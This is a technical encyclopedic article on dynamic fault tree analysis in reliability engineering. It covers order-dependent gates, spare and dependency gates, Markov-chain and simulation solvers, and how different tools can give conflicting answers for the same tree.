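# Dynamic fault trees and other extensions of fault tree analysis

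## Why the order of failures matters, and the gates that express it

Fault tree analysis is a reliability engineering method that traces the failure of a system back to the failures of its parts. An analyst picks one unwanted outcome, such as the loss of electrical power in an aircraft, and asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those, until only failures of single components remain. Engineers use the resulting diagram, called a fault tree, to find the weak points of a design and estimate how likely the outcome is. The result of an ordinary fault tree depends only on which components have failed. A dynamic fault tree adds symbols for failures that depend on order, for standby spares, and for components whose failure disables others. *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd, 1992) sets out this extension for computers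 that must keep running when some of their parts fail.

The ordinary method is about thirty years older. According to Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (1963), written for the Minuteman nuclear missile, Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in a launch control safety study dated 15 September 1962. The trees showed which faults could permit an undesirable event such as an inadvertent launch, and matching Boolean equations made its probability easier to calculate. Ericson (1999), in a history of the technique, credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs but dates it to 1961.

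### Static fault trees

The leaves of a fault tree are basic events. Each usually stands for the failure of one component, and the analyst supplies its probability. The root is the top event, the system failure under study. Each gate between the leaves and the root is a rule for combining the events below it into an event above it.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's manual of the method, illustrates the common gates with simple hardware examples. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs. For example, a valve may be closed because its hardware failed, somebody closed it by mistake, or it was being tested. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all inputs occur, as when a power line goes dead because two fuel cells and a battery have all failed. The output of a voting gate occurs if at least k of its N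 inputs occur. For example, a system with three parallel trains of equipment may fail once any two are down. AND and OR gates are voting gates with k = N and k = 1, respectively.

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed to do so. The system with three trains A, B and C has the minimal cut sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, and an engineer can see its weaknesses from that list without knowing any failure probabilities. When these are known, the usual aim is to calculate the unreliability, which is the probability that the system fails within a given time. If each train has an independent 0.1 chance of failing during a mission, the probability that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 and the probability that all three fail is 0.001, so the unreliability is 0.028. For a component with a constant failure rate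 λ, the probability of failure within time t is 1 − e^(−λt).

A tree with only these gates is a static fault tree, in which the set of basic events that have occurred determines whether the top event has occurred. Such trees are also coherent, meaning that if a set of failures brings the system down, any larger set that includes those failures does too.

### A backup and its switch

Many real systems violate the static assumption, and a very small one can show how. A primary unit P does the work. A backup B stands by, already powered and so as liable to fail as P. A switch S transfers the work to B when P fails. The switch can fail only by losing its ability to make the transfer.

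If P and B both fail, in either order, the system is lost. It is also lost if the switch S fails and then P fails, because nothing can bring B into use, even though B still works. But if P fails first, the switch brings B into use, and a later failure of the switch does no harm. The pair {S, P} therefore causes the top event only when S fails first, and a cut set cannot record that order.

Cut sequences can express the order of failures. A cut sequence is a list of failures, in order of time, that causes the top event. The survey *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) gives the cut sequences of this same system as (S, P), (P, B) and (B, P). The sequence (P, S) is missing because the backup is already carrying the load when the switch fails. The system then fails only if B also fails, which (P, B) already covers.

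Suppose that all three parts have the same constant failure rate and that each has a 0.1 chance of failing during the mission. Write p and b for the probabilities that P and B fail within the mission, and q for the probability that S and P both fail within it, S first. The two routes to system failure can coincide, so the analyst adds them and subtracts the overlap:

unreliability = p·b + q − b·q

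In general, q is the integral over the mission of the probability density of P failing at time u, multiplied by the probability that S has failed by u. With identical failure rates, the integral is unnecessary. The probability that both P and S fail is 0.01 and the two orders are equally likely, so q is 0.005. The unreliability is 0.01 + 0.005 − 0.0005 = 0.0145.

An analyst restricted to static gates can approximate this in two ways. Putting an ordinary AND gate over S and P counts the harmless order as a failure and gives 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.019, about 31% too high. Leaving the switch out gives 0.010, about 31% too low. The AND version may be good enough for a rough safety case because it overestimates the risk. It is less useful for comparing designs, since an engineer deciding whether to buy a better switch or a better backup would think the switch matters about twice as much as it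 does.

A third option, described by Stamatelatos and colleagues, is to keep the static tree and add "switch fails before primary" as an event with its own probability. For constant rates, they give that probability as the switch's failure rate divided by the sum of the two rates. This ratio is the chance that the switch fails first given unlimited time. In a short mission with rare failures, if both parts fail, either order is about equally likely, whatever their rates. The ratio is therefore correct here, where it equals one half, but it is the wrong factor to multiply by when the rates are unequal.

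### The four gates of 1992

Dugan and colleagues used the same arrangement of active unit, standby and switch to explain why they wanted new gates. They studied highly redundant computers for aircraft and spacecraft, whose reliability depends on spares, fault recovery and the order of events. Markov chains, which model a system as a set of states with rates of moving between them, could describe all of that, but building one by hand was tedious and error-prone. So they let the engineer draw a tree with a few extra gates and had software convert it into a Markov chain. They assumed independent faults, constant failure rates, short missions and no repair during use.

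The PAND, or priority-AND, gate supplies what the switch example lacks. Its output occurs if both inputs A and B have occurred and A occurred before B. With S on the left and P on the right, it expresses exactly the dangerous order. For three events in order, the 1992 definition feeds the output of one PAND into the left input of another, while later definitions simply allow more inputs and require them to fail from left to right. Once the right input has failed first, the gate can never fail, and it is then fail-safe. (What happens when both inputs fail at the same instant is a separate matter, on which definitions differ.)

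Dugan and colleagues took this gate from *On the Quantitative Analysis of Priority-AND Failure Logic* (Fussell, Aber and Rahl, 1976), which gives an exact and an approximate way to calculate its probability for independent components with constant failure rates and no repair. The idea seems to be older, since Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide that replaced an edition of January 1966, already lists a PRIORITY AND gate. The guide's example is an aircraft electrical system that switches automatically to emergency power. A failure of the automatic switch contributes to the loss of power only if it happens before the main source fails.

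A PAND can also express competition for a spare. One of the 1992 case studies is a parallel computer with sixteen processors, four attached to each of four network elements. Twelve processors work in four groups of three, and the other four are spares. In one layout, each network element has its own spare, which can replace any processor on that element. A group then loses a processor if that processor and the spare both fail, or if the processor fails after the spare has replaced a neighbour on the same element. A PAND represents the second case, with the neighbours' failures as its left input and the processor's own failure as its right input.

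The functional dependency (FDEP) gate models a component whose failure makes other components fail or become unusable. It has one trigger, which may be a basic event or the output of another gate, and one or more dependent basic events. When the trigger occurs, all the dependent events occur at once. A dependent component can also fail by itself, without affecting the trigger. In the parallel computer, the trigger is the failure of a network element, and the dependent events are the failures of the four processors that can communicate only through it. The processors may still work electrically, but the system can no longer use them. The original gate also had an output that repeated the state of the trigger. Later authors treat this output as a dummy, since only the effect on the dependent events matters.

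The cold-spare gate, CSP, has one primary input and one or more alternates, all of them basic events. Only the primary is powered at the start, and an alternate cannot fail until it is powered. When the primary fails, the first alternate is powered and takes over. If that fails, the second takes over, and so on in the order drawn. The output occurs when all the inputs have occurred. However, if an alternate is also a dependent event of an FDEP gate, the trigger can make it unusable before it is powered.

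The parallel computer gives an example of this gate too, with one spare for each group of three and all four spares on the same network element. Keeping the spares unpowered instead of running them made the system about 35% less likely to fail in a ten-hour mission. Dugan and colleagues called the improvement modest. In both versions, most of the risk came from second faults that occurred while the computer was recovering from a first. Unpowered spares reduced the probability of failure from that cause by about 39% and the probability of running out of processors by about 23%.

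The SEQ, or sequence-enforcing, gate constrains its inputs to occur from left to right, so the second cannot occur until the first has. The software therefore leaves states with any other order out of the Markov chain it generates. The 1992 example is a pool of spares in the avionics of a fighter aircraft. In its simplified form, two pairs of processors share two spares, six units in all. The first two failures use up the spares, leaving two full pairs, and the system then fails when both members of either pair fail. The tree uses one basic event for all six units until the spares run out, and separate basic events for the two pairs after that. A 2-of-6 voting gate triggers the change after the second failure. An FDEP gate then stops the six-unit event from producing further failures, and SEQ gates allow the events for the pairs, which they had blocked until then. The voting, FDEP and SEQ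 gates do not connect to the top event and only control which failures are possible at which time.

### From cold spares to the general SPARE gate

Many spares are warm, meaning partly powered. The 1992 gates had no direct way to describe a warm spare, so Dugan and colleagues had to combine several gates to represent one. Their example is a computing node with four active processors and a warm spare. The node fails when a second processor fails. An active processor has a failure rate of 1.99 per million hours, and the spare has a rate of 1.0. A pair of basic events represents the five processors before any failure, with the spare at its lower rate. The first failure turns off both events through an FDEP gate and turns on another event through a SEQ gate. This new event represents the four surviving processors, all now at the full rate.

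The general SPARE gate expresses the same information as a dormancy factor for each spare, usually written α, which is the spare's failure rate while unused divided by its normal failure rate. A cold spare has α = 0, a hot spare has α = 1, and the warm spare in the computing node has α of about 0.5. The older cold-spare gate is the special case where α = 0. Stamatelatos and colleagues described the SPARE gate in this form in 2002.

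Ruijters and Stoelinga write the effect of dormancy as a correction to the spare's failure time. For example, suppose a spare would last 1,000 hours in continuous use, α = 0.2, and the primary fails at hour 500. Waiting uses up 0.2 × 500 = 100 hours of the spare's life, so it has 900 left and fails at hour 1,400. If the primary had lasted beyond hour 5,000, the spare would have failed while dormant.

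With a perfect switch and the same failure rates as before, P and B alone have an unreliability of 0.010 if the backup is hot, about 0.0076 if α = 0.5, and about 0.0052 if the backup is cold. A cold backup also removes the cut sequence (B, P), because B cannot fail before P.

Several SPARE gates can share a spare. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018), a study of the exact meaning of dynamic gates, explains the rules with a motorcycle that carries one spare wheel. The front and rear wheels each have a SPARE gate, and the spare wheel is an input to both. When a wheel fails, its gate "claims" the next input to the right that still works and that no other gate has claimed. If the front wheel fails first, the front gate claims the spare. If any wheel fails after that, the gate using it has nothing left to claim, so the gate fails and so does the motorcycle. A SPARE gate can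 therefore fail while one of its inputs still works, because another gate is using that input. This differs from the simplest description of the gate, in which the output occurs once all inputs have failed.

When a gate in active use claims the spare wheel, it also activates the wheel, which from then on fails at its full rate instead of its dormant rate. The gates of 1992 accepted only basic events as spares. Junges and colleagues also allow a spare to be a whole subtree, such as a standby computer with its own processor and memory, whose parts all become active together.

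### Gates that are easy to confuse

PAND and SEQ are easy to confuse because both concern events in left-to-right order and their outputs can have almost the same probability. The inputs of a PAND may fail in any order, but its output occurs only if they fail from left to right, whereas a SEQ makes any other order impossible. For two components with the failure rates of the switch example, the output of a PAND has a probability of 0.005. If a SEQ instead prevents the second component from failing until the first has failed, the probability that both fail within the mission is about 0.0052. Over a very long time, the PAND output occurs in only half of all cases, because in the other half the right-hand component fails first and leaves the gate fail-safe. Under the SEQ, both components always eventually fail in order. A SEQ is therefore right only if the second component cannot fail before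 the first.

A SEQ closely resembles a cold spare, in which the second unit also cannot fail until the first has. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that a cold-spare gate can replace a SEQ as long as the inputs do not also feed other gates. According to *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), SPARE gates also cannot model a SEQ whose inputs are gates.

If a processor is lost when either it or its network element fails, an analyst can replace the FDEP with static OR gates, putting one over the two failure events wherever the processor appears in the tree. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) contains a machine-checked proof that the two models are equivalent, since in both the processor is lost at the earlier of the two failure times. When components can be repaired, the OR gate remains correct only if repairing the network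 element also brings the processors back. If each processor then needs its own repair, the OR gate would show it as working too early.

Even without repair, OR gates cannot always replace an FDEP. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* explains that the FDEP is only a convenient shorthand in static trees, but that other gates cannot always express it in dynamic trees. For example, if the dependent component is a spare and the spare gate accepts only basic events, the gate cannot take an OR gate as an input. Mutual dependence is another obstacle. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a thermal control system and a power system that each need the other. Two FDEP gates can express this, but two OR gates would each have the other as an input, and a fault tree may not contain such a loop.

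### When a worse component makes a safer system

Static trees are coherent, but a tree with a PAND gate may not be. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that a higher failure rate for the right-hand input can make the gate less likely to fail. In the switch example, that input is P. The faster P wears out, the more likely it is to fail before the switch does, and the gate doesn't fail when its inputs fail in that order.

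The size of the effect depends on how unreliable P already is. If the switch keeps a 0.1 chance of failure and only P's failure rate increases, the probability of the PAND output first rises from 0.005 to a peak of about 0.031, when P has roughly an 83% chance of failing during the mission. It then falls to about 0.010 when P's average life is a tenth of the mission. The unreliability of the whole system likewise rises to a peak near 0.120 and then drops to about 0.109, even though the only change to the design is a worse primary unit.

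For components that rarely fail, then, a worse P still means a worse system in this tree, and an analyst may never see the reversal. Ruijters and Stoelinga say that when it does appear, it is often a sign of a modelling error or a poor design, since the inputs of a PAND usually feed other parts of the tree. The switch example is a poor design. An early failure of P lowers the calculated probability of system failure because it moves the work to B before the switch has had time to break, which gives an engineer reason to ask why B is not the primary unit.

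## How failure probabilities are computed

An analyst can solve a static tree from the probability of each basic event at the end of the mission. But if a gate depends on the order of failures or on when a spare starts work, the solver has to follow the system through time. Most solvers do this with a Markov chain. Each state records which components have failed and any part of the failure order that still matters. Most transitions represent the failure of one component.

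### One unit and one spare

An example is a system with a primary unit with failure rate λ and one spare with dormancy factor d, joined by a perfect switch. Both units work at the start. The primary fails at rate λ and the dormant spare at rate dλ, so the chain leaves this state at rate λ(1 + d). Whichever unit fails first, the remaining one is then in active use and fails at rate λ, at which point the system fails.

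Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities that no unit, one unit and both units have failed by time t. Their rates of change are

p₀′ = −λ(1 + d)p₀

p₁′ = λ(1 + d)p₀ − λp₁

p₂′ = λp₁

With both units working at the start, the unreliability is

p₂ = 1 − [(1 + d)e^(−λt) − e^(−(1+d)λt)] / d

for a warm or hot spare, and 1 − (1 + λt)e^(−λt) for a cold one. With the same 0.1 chance of failure as before, e^(−λt) = 0.9, and the formulas give the earlier figures of 0.0052 for d = 0, 0.0076 for d = 0.5 and 0.0100 for d = 1.

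The 1992 assumptions simplify the chain. With constant rates, it needs no record of each component's age. With independent faults, the rates of the working components add. Without repair, the chain moves only towards failure. An analyst can relax the assumption of constant rates by modelling a component's lifetime as several exponential stages in a row, but, as Katoen and Stoelinga (2017) point out in *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods*, this makes the chain larger.

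The main difficulty is the number of states. Ten components have 1,024 possible sets of failures, but 9,864,101 possible histories if the solver tracks the order of every failure. Critics of dynamic trees call this growth state explosion.

### The parallel computer of 1992

Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd converted their trees with the Hybrid Automated Reliability Predictor (HARP), software from Duke University and NASA's Langley Research Center. HARP also inserts a separate model of fault recovery at each failure in the chain. It can model recovery separately because faults arrive weeks or months apart, while recovery takes seconds or less.

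Failed recovery from faults can account for most of a system's failure probability. In the tutorial *Advanced Fault Tree Applications using HARP*, Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1993) analysed a small computer with three processors, two memories and one bus. Its unreliability was 4.53 × 10⁻⁵, of which 3.53 × 10⁻⁵ came from single faults that the recovery procedure failed to contain. Almost all the rest came from the bus. A tree that assumed perfect recovery would have understated the unreliability by a factor of more than four.

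The larger study concerned the parallel computer with sixteen processors on four network elements. A processor fails at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and a network element at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Recovery from a processor fault takes 3.6 seconds on average, and a second fault in that time brings the system down. The tutorial gives these best-case results for a ten-hour mission, in units of 10⁻⁸:

| Arrangement of spares | Unreliability | Loss of network elements | Loss of processors | Second fault during recovery |
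|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hot spare on each network element | 20.7 | 17.4 | 0.327 | 3.02 |
| One hot spare for each group of three | 4.06 | 0.135 | 0.910 | 3.02 |
| One cold spare for each group of three | 2.64 | 0.104 | 0.705 | 1.83 |

Two of these entries are easy to check by hand. In the first arrangement, losing any two network elements is fatal, because it removes two processors from at least one group along with the spares that could have replaced them. There are six such pairs, and each element has a 0.00017 chance of failing in ten hours, so the probability is about 6 × (0.00017)² = 17.3 × 10⁻⁸. For second faults, sixteen running processors produce 0.0176 faults per mission on average. Each fault is followed by a period of 0.001 hours in which the other nineteen units fail at a combined rate of 0.00172 per hour. The product of these three numbers is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸.

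The first arrangement is therefore about five times as likely to fail as the second, although both use the same number of hot spares. Moving the spares affects the probability of failure far more than switching them off does.

HARP built the chains only up to two or three component failures and computed two bounds, an optimistic one that counts the unexplored states as working and a pessimistic one that counts them as failed. For the second arrangement, stopping after two failures gave 123 states and bounds of 4.06 × 10⁻⁸ and 24.2 × 10⁻⁸. Including a third failure lowered the upper bound to 4.07 × 10⁻⁸, but the chain grew to 961 states and the run time rose from 99 to 2,653 seconds on a workstation of the period. Stopping early works because more than three failures in ten hours are very unlikely, but the bounds would be much wider on a long mission.

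### Solving the tree in modules

Converting a whole tree into a Markov chain is wasteful if only a small part of it is dynamic. Gulati and Dugan (1997), in *A Modular Approach for Analyzing Static and Dynamic Fault Trees*, proposed solving each module with whichever suitable method takes the least computation. They built this into a program called DIFtree. Its successor Galileo, which Dugan (2000) describes in *Galileo*, works the same way.

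The program first finds the modules by walking through the tree from the top, branch by branch, and numbering its visits. A gate is the top of a module if the walk visits everything below the gate only between its first and last visits to the gate itself. A gate fails this test if an event below it also feeds another part of the tree. The time needed is proportional to the size of the tree.

For a static module, the program builds a binary decision diagram, which takes one basic event at a time and splits the calculation into the case where the event has occurred and the case where it has not. For the system of three trains that fails when two are down, the first split is on whether train A has failed. If it has, the system fails if B or C also fails, which has probability 0.19. If it has not, both B and C must fail, which has probability 0.01. The unreliability is 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01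 = 0.028, as before. The diagram stays compact because branches that lead to the same remaining calculation share a single copy of it.

The program solves each dynamic module by building a Markov chain. It then replaces each solved module with a single basic event of the same probability and continues up the tree. Gulati and Dugan give the example of three independent chains of 1,000 states each, which are much easier to handle than one chain of 10⁹ states. Where recovery is imperfect, the new basic event must also include the share of the module's failures that recovery did not contain. Otherwise the program treats all the module's failures as contained and underestimates the risk.

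Modules do not help below a dynamic gate, and Gulati and Dugan's program does not look for them there. The output probability of a PAND depends on when its inputs fail as well as how likely they are to fail. Suppose its left input is a pair of hot units that fails when both have failed, its right input is a third component, and each of the three has a 0.1 chance of failing. The exact probability of the output is 0.00033. Replacing the pair with one constant-rate event with the correct final probability, 0.01, gives 0.00049, which is 48% too high. The pair tends to fail late in the mission because both units must fail, while the substitute fails at a nearly even rate throughout.

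Shared causes can also prevent a tree from being divided into modules. In the parallel computer, each network element supports processors from several groups, so the FDEP gates link the groups and no group is a module. The method also gives the probability of failure by a chosen time, but not directly the mean time to failure. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) approximates the mean for static trees by solving the tree at many time points and integrating.

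Basgöze and colleagues also report that DIFtree and Galileo had both been unavailable for more than a decade. Galileo's text format is still used, however. A file names the top event and lists each gate with its inputs and each basic event with its parameters. In the motorcycle example from the documentation of Storm, a current solver, the spare wheel's entry includes "lambda=1.0 dorm=0.1", which sets its failure rate to 1.0 and its dormancy factor to 0.1. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a toolchain that takes trees containing both faults and deliberate attacks and translates them into this format, so that Storm or another solver can analyse them.

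### Dividing the mission into intervals

Analysts can avoid listing the states of the whole system by using a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Hichem Boudali and Joanne Bechta Dugan divided the mission into n intervals and gave each component a variable with n + 1 values, one for failure in each interval and one for survival. In the table for an AND gate, the gate fails in the later of its inputs' intervals. The same is true for a PAND gate if the left input failed in an earlier interval than the right. Otherwise, the PAND gate does not fail.

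Dividing time into intervals introduces an error because the table does not record the order of two failures in the same interval. Suppose a PAND has two identical components, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, and a failure is equally likely to occur in any of n intervals. The chance that both components fail in the same interval is n × (0.1/n)² = 0.01/n. The computed probability of gate failure is 0.005 + 0.005/n if ties count as failures of the gate and 0.005 − 0.005/n if they do not. With ten intervals, this gives 0.0055 or 0.0045, while the exact answer is 0.005. A hundred intervals reduce the error to 1%, but the table for this one gate must then cover 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations of inputs.

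Stefania Montani and colleagues used a dynamic Bayesian network instead, in a tool called RADYBAN. It has variables for the state of each component now and one time step later, and the solver applies the same tables at every step. This keeps the tables small, but the length of the step affects the answer. If a newly activated spare in the cold spare example above cannot fail until the next step, the computed unreliability is 0.0047 with ten steps and 0.0051 with a hundred. The exact value is 0.0052.

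Both methods use a Bayesian network, so they can also compute how likely each component is to have failed, given that the system has failed. This is useful for diagnosis.

### Simulation and rare failures

Simulation estimates the failure probability without listing the system's states. In each run, the program draws a random lifetime for each component, traces the resulting failures through the tree and records whether the top event occurs before the mission ends. The estimate is the share of runs in which it does. According to Katoen and Stoelinga, simulation needs very little memory, runs easily on many processors at once and accepts almost any distribution of lifetimes and repair times.

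The weakness of simulation is that safety-critical systems seldom fail. To estimate a probability with a relative standard error of 10%, a simulation has to produce about 100 failures. For the parallel computer with cold spares, that would take roughly 3.8 billion simulated missions.

Rare-event methods reduce the number of simulation runs needed to estimate a small failure probability. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for the change. Importance splitting divides the path to failure into stages. If a system fails only after three successive steps, each with a 1% chance, plain simulation produces one failure in a million runs on average. A splitting program can instead start 1,000 runs, start another 1,000 from the points where some of them completed the first step, and do the same after the second. It then multiplies the fractions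 of runs that completed each step. The program needs a measure of how close a state is to failure, which *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) derives automatically from the tree.

That measure can miss what matters in a dynamic tree, where the danger may depend on the timing of the next failures. Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, therefore included the time left before each component's next failure or repair. They tested the idea on four repairable components under nested PAND gates. Plain simulation needed 318 million runs and 30 hours to put the probability of failure near 5.2 × 10⁻⁷. With only 30 minutes for each method, the results were as follows:

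| Method | Estimate (× 10⁻⁷) | Margin of error (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.8 | ± 3.6 |
| Splitting without timing | 7.1 | ± 7.0 |
| Splitting with timing, looking back 10 steps from failure | 4.3 | ± 1.4 |
| Splitting with timing, looking back 22 steps | 11 | ± 4.6 |

The plain estimate corresponds to a single failure in 5.4 million runs. Timing information clearly helped, but more of it is not always better. In the last row, the extra stages used up computing time and the interval missed the true value. Dengler and colleagues designed this tree to highlight the benefit of timing, so the gain on an ordinary tree may be smaller.

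### How serious state explosion is in practice

Katoen and Stoelinga say the earlier authors they cite were far too pessimistic in considering Markov chains unrealistic for large dynamic trees. Part of their evidence is a comparison of Galileo with CORAL, a later tool that builds the chain in steps. CORAL gives each gate and basic event its own small model, which exchanges signals with its neighbours. It combines two models, hides the signals that no other model uses, merges states that behave identically, and repeats this until one model is left.

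On one version of the parallel computer, Galileo took 13,111 seconds and CORAL took 65, and both computed an unreliability of 0.01922. The largest chain had 32,757 states in Galileo and 1,325 in CORAL. CORAL also solved larger versions on which Galileo ran out of memory. On a small cardiac-assist system, however, Galileo needed 8 states and 1 second, while CORAL needed 36 states and 94 seconds. There were so few states to merge that handling the small models probably took more time than merging saved.

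CORAL's successor, DFTCalc, kept this approach. Storm, a general program for checking probabilistic models, went back to building one chain for the whole tree, but it avoids creating states that make no difference. In the example of a primary unit P, a backup B and a switch S, the three components have 16 possible failure histories, but most of these don't need a separate state. Once S has failed, B is irrelevant. S is irrelevant once B has failed, or once P has failed and B has taken over. After any first failure, then, exactly one component can still bring the system down. If all three components have the same failure rate λ, the three possible situations after a first failure merge into one state, which leaves a chain of three states with rates 3λ and λ. The system's unreliability is 1 − (3 × 0.9 − 0.9³)/2 = 0.0145, which matches the earlier calculation.

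Storm applies this idea of "don't care" components throughout a tree. It also treats identical subtrees as interchangeable, so it counts how many have failed without recording which ones. In *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016) report that their version was 100 to 10,000 times as fast as DFTCalc on most of their benchmarks. Katoen and Stoelinga add that some of the difference comes from the underlying software, and that DFTCalc's method sometimes needs less memory.

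Simplifying the tree before building any states also helps. Using 29 rules for replacing parts of a tree with equivalent ones, DFTCalc solved 174 of 183 test trees within its time and memory limits, up from 125 without the rules. Katoen (2023) notes in *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis* that 22 of the rules have machine-checked proofs, though the proofs do not cover SPARE or FDEP gates.

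Katoen gives the example of a tree that Boudali and Dugan designed in 2005 so that its Markov chain would be practically impossible to solve without simplification. Storm's reductions cut the chain from 66,001 states to 514 and the solution time from 1.073 seconds to 0.015. Better general-purpose software and faster computers had already made this tree easy to solve without the reductions. A harder test is the emergency power supply of a nuclear plant, which the French energy company EDF had proposed as a challenge. Its tree has 107 basic events and about 200 elements in all, a quarter of them dynamic gates, and Storm solved it in 14 seconds.

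For trees that are still too large, Storm, like the earlier HARP, explores part of the chain and bounds the rest, but it prioritizes the states likely to matter most. Katoen and Stoelinga found that this quickly gives a lower bound on the mean time to failure, while 90% to 99% of the computing time goes into tightening the upper bound. An engineer who only has to show that a system lasts long enough can stop the computation early, once the lower bound is high enough.

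Basgöze and colleagues revived Galileo's combination of modules and decision diagrams in Storm and solved nearly all of 124 dynamic trees within a second each. However, the test set favours the method, because they made forty of the trees by replacing one basic event in a static benchmark with a small dynamic subtree, and adapted eight railway trees to contain modules. They acknowledge that large dynamic modules remain a problem.

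The developers of the newer tools ran all these comparisons themselves, on trees they selected. The results show that many realistic dynamic trees are now easy to solve, but not how often an engineer will meet a hard one. The worst case remains exponential, and a solver can merge or separate little in a tree whose components all have different failure rates and share many causes of failure.

Engineers can now use these methods without writing code. SAFEST, which the Storm project released in March 2023, adds a graphical editor and a step-by-step simulator of failures. Volk, Irshad and colleagues (2023) report in *SAFEST* that they successfully analysed trees with several hundred elements. In *Modular Criticality Analysis for Dynamic Fault Trees*, Sher, Stoelinga and Volk (2024) extended the modular method to identify which component matters most to the system's reliability, and again found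 that the method limits state explosion.

Realistic lifetimes are harder to handle. Carnevali, Fantechi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Stochastic Fault Trees for Proactive Maintenance of Railway Vehicles* that tools for dynamic trees either restrict failure times to distributions a Markov chain can represent or rely on simulation. They fitted more flexible distributions to maintenance records for the traction control units of Italian regional trains and solved the model numerically, using a tree with only static gates.

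## Why one tree can have several answers

A static tree and its failure rates determine one probability of failure. The calculations so far assume the same of dynamic trees, but it isn't true of all of them. Katoen gives a small example with two basic events, A and B. X is an OR gate over A and B, and the top event Z is a PAND gate with X on the left and B on the right. A fails at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time and B at 0.5. For the probability that Z fails within one time unit, DFTCalc gives 0.0175 and Storm gives 0.3935.

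The tools' answers differ because of the case where B fails first, not because of an arithmetical error. If A fails first, both tools give the same result. X fails with A, and when B fails later, the inputs of Z have failed from left to right, so Z fails. If B fails first, its failure affects Z both directly, as the right input, and through X, the left input. The result then depends on which effect the solver works out first.

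If the solver updates X first, both inputs have failed by the time it reaches Z, and Z fails. Z then fails whenever B does, so

unreliability = 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.3935

If the solver updates Z first, it finds that B has failed while X still works, and Z becomes fail-safe. X fails one step later in the calculation, at the same instant of system time, but that no longer matters. Z can now fail only if A fails before B. The probability that A is the first to fail, within the time unit, is (0.1/0.6)(1 − e^(−0.6)) = 0.0752. This includes cases in which B survives to the end, which have probability e^(−0.5)(1 − e^(−0.1)) = 0.0577 and do not count. Therefore

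unreliability = 0.0752 − 0.0577 = 0.0175

Junges and colleagues classify DFTCalc's rules as letting failures spread in any order. Taken literally, that would make 0.0175 the lower end of a range up to 0.3935, but the tool's formal definition points to a single value. Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues, in *DFTCalc*, specify that all the small models that share a signal respond to it in the same step. B's failure signal therefore reaches X and Z together, and Z is already fail-safe by the time X sends its own signal. DFTCalc leaves the order open only when two different signals are ready at the same moment, for example because an FDEP has made two components fail.

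### Ties at a PAND gate

Two independent components with continuous lifetimes have zero probability of failing at the same instant, so a PAND over two unconnected basic events is not ambiguous. Ties arise when one failure reaches both inputs, either through a shared event, as in Katoen's example, or through an FDEP.

An inclusive PAND fails if its inputs fail from left to right or at the same time. An exclusive PAND requires each input to fail strictly before the next, so simultaneous failures leave it fail-safe. With an exclusive gate, Katoen's example gives 0.0175 whichever gate the solver updates first. Junges and colleagues list DFTCalc's PAND as exclusive, another reason to expect a single value from that tool.

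The difference can be large even in an ordinary design. Suppose A and B are the inputs of a PAND, both depend on a power supply through an FDEP, and each of the three has a 0.1 chance of failing by itself during the mission. The exclusive gate fails with probability 0.0093 and the inclusive gate with probability 0.0997. About 90% of the inclusive figure comes from missions in which the power supply fails first.

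Rauzy (2015), in *Towards a Sound Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees*, also finds a third option acceptable, leaving the outcome of a tie undetermined. He suggests giving analysts several PAND gates to choose from, and says that a tree in which an FDEP triggers both inputs of a PAND is probably incorrect.

*A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (Monti, D'Argenio and Budde, 2019) uses the inclusive rule. If the right input fails, the gate becomes fail-safe only when time passes and the left input is still working. The order in which a solver processes simultaneous failures therefore has no effect, and Z has an unreliability of 0.3935 whether the solver starts with X or with Z.

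### Three choices that separate five definitions

Junges and colleagues compared five published sets of rules for dynamic trees and found that three choices are enough to tell them all apart:

| Rules | How failures spread | When an FDEP acts | How a conflict is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | From the bottom up | Before the gates | At random |
| DFTCalc | In any order | In any order | Left open |
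| Storm | From the bottom up | After the gates | Left open |
| Petri-net translation of 2005 | In any order | In any order | At random |
| Petri-net translation of 2018 | From the bottom up | Before the gates | Left open |

Storm spreads failures from the bottom up, updating all the inputs of a gate before the gate itself, so it updates X before Z.

For similar reasons, the answer can depend on when the solver applies an FDEP. Suppose an inclusive PAND has A on the left and B on the right, and an FDEP makes A fail whenever B does. When B fails first, the gate fails if the solver applies the FDEP before evaluating the PAND, because both inputs have then failed. If the solver evaluates the PAND first, only B has failed and the gate becomes fail-safe. With Katoen's failure rates, the answers are again 0.3935 and 0.0175, because A now fails at the earlier of the two failure times, just as X did.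 But Storm applies the FDEP last, so it gives 0.0175 here and 0.3935 for the tree with the OR gate. Replacing the FDEP with a seemingly equivalent OR gate can therefore change the answer by a factor of more than 22, even though the system is the same.

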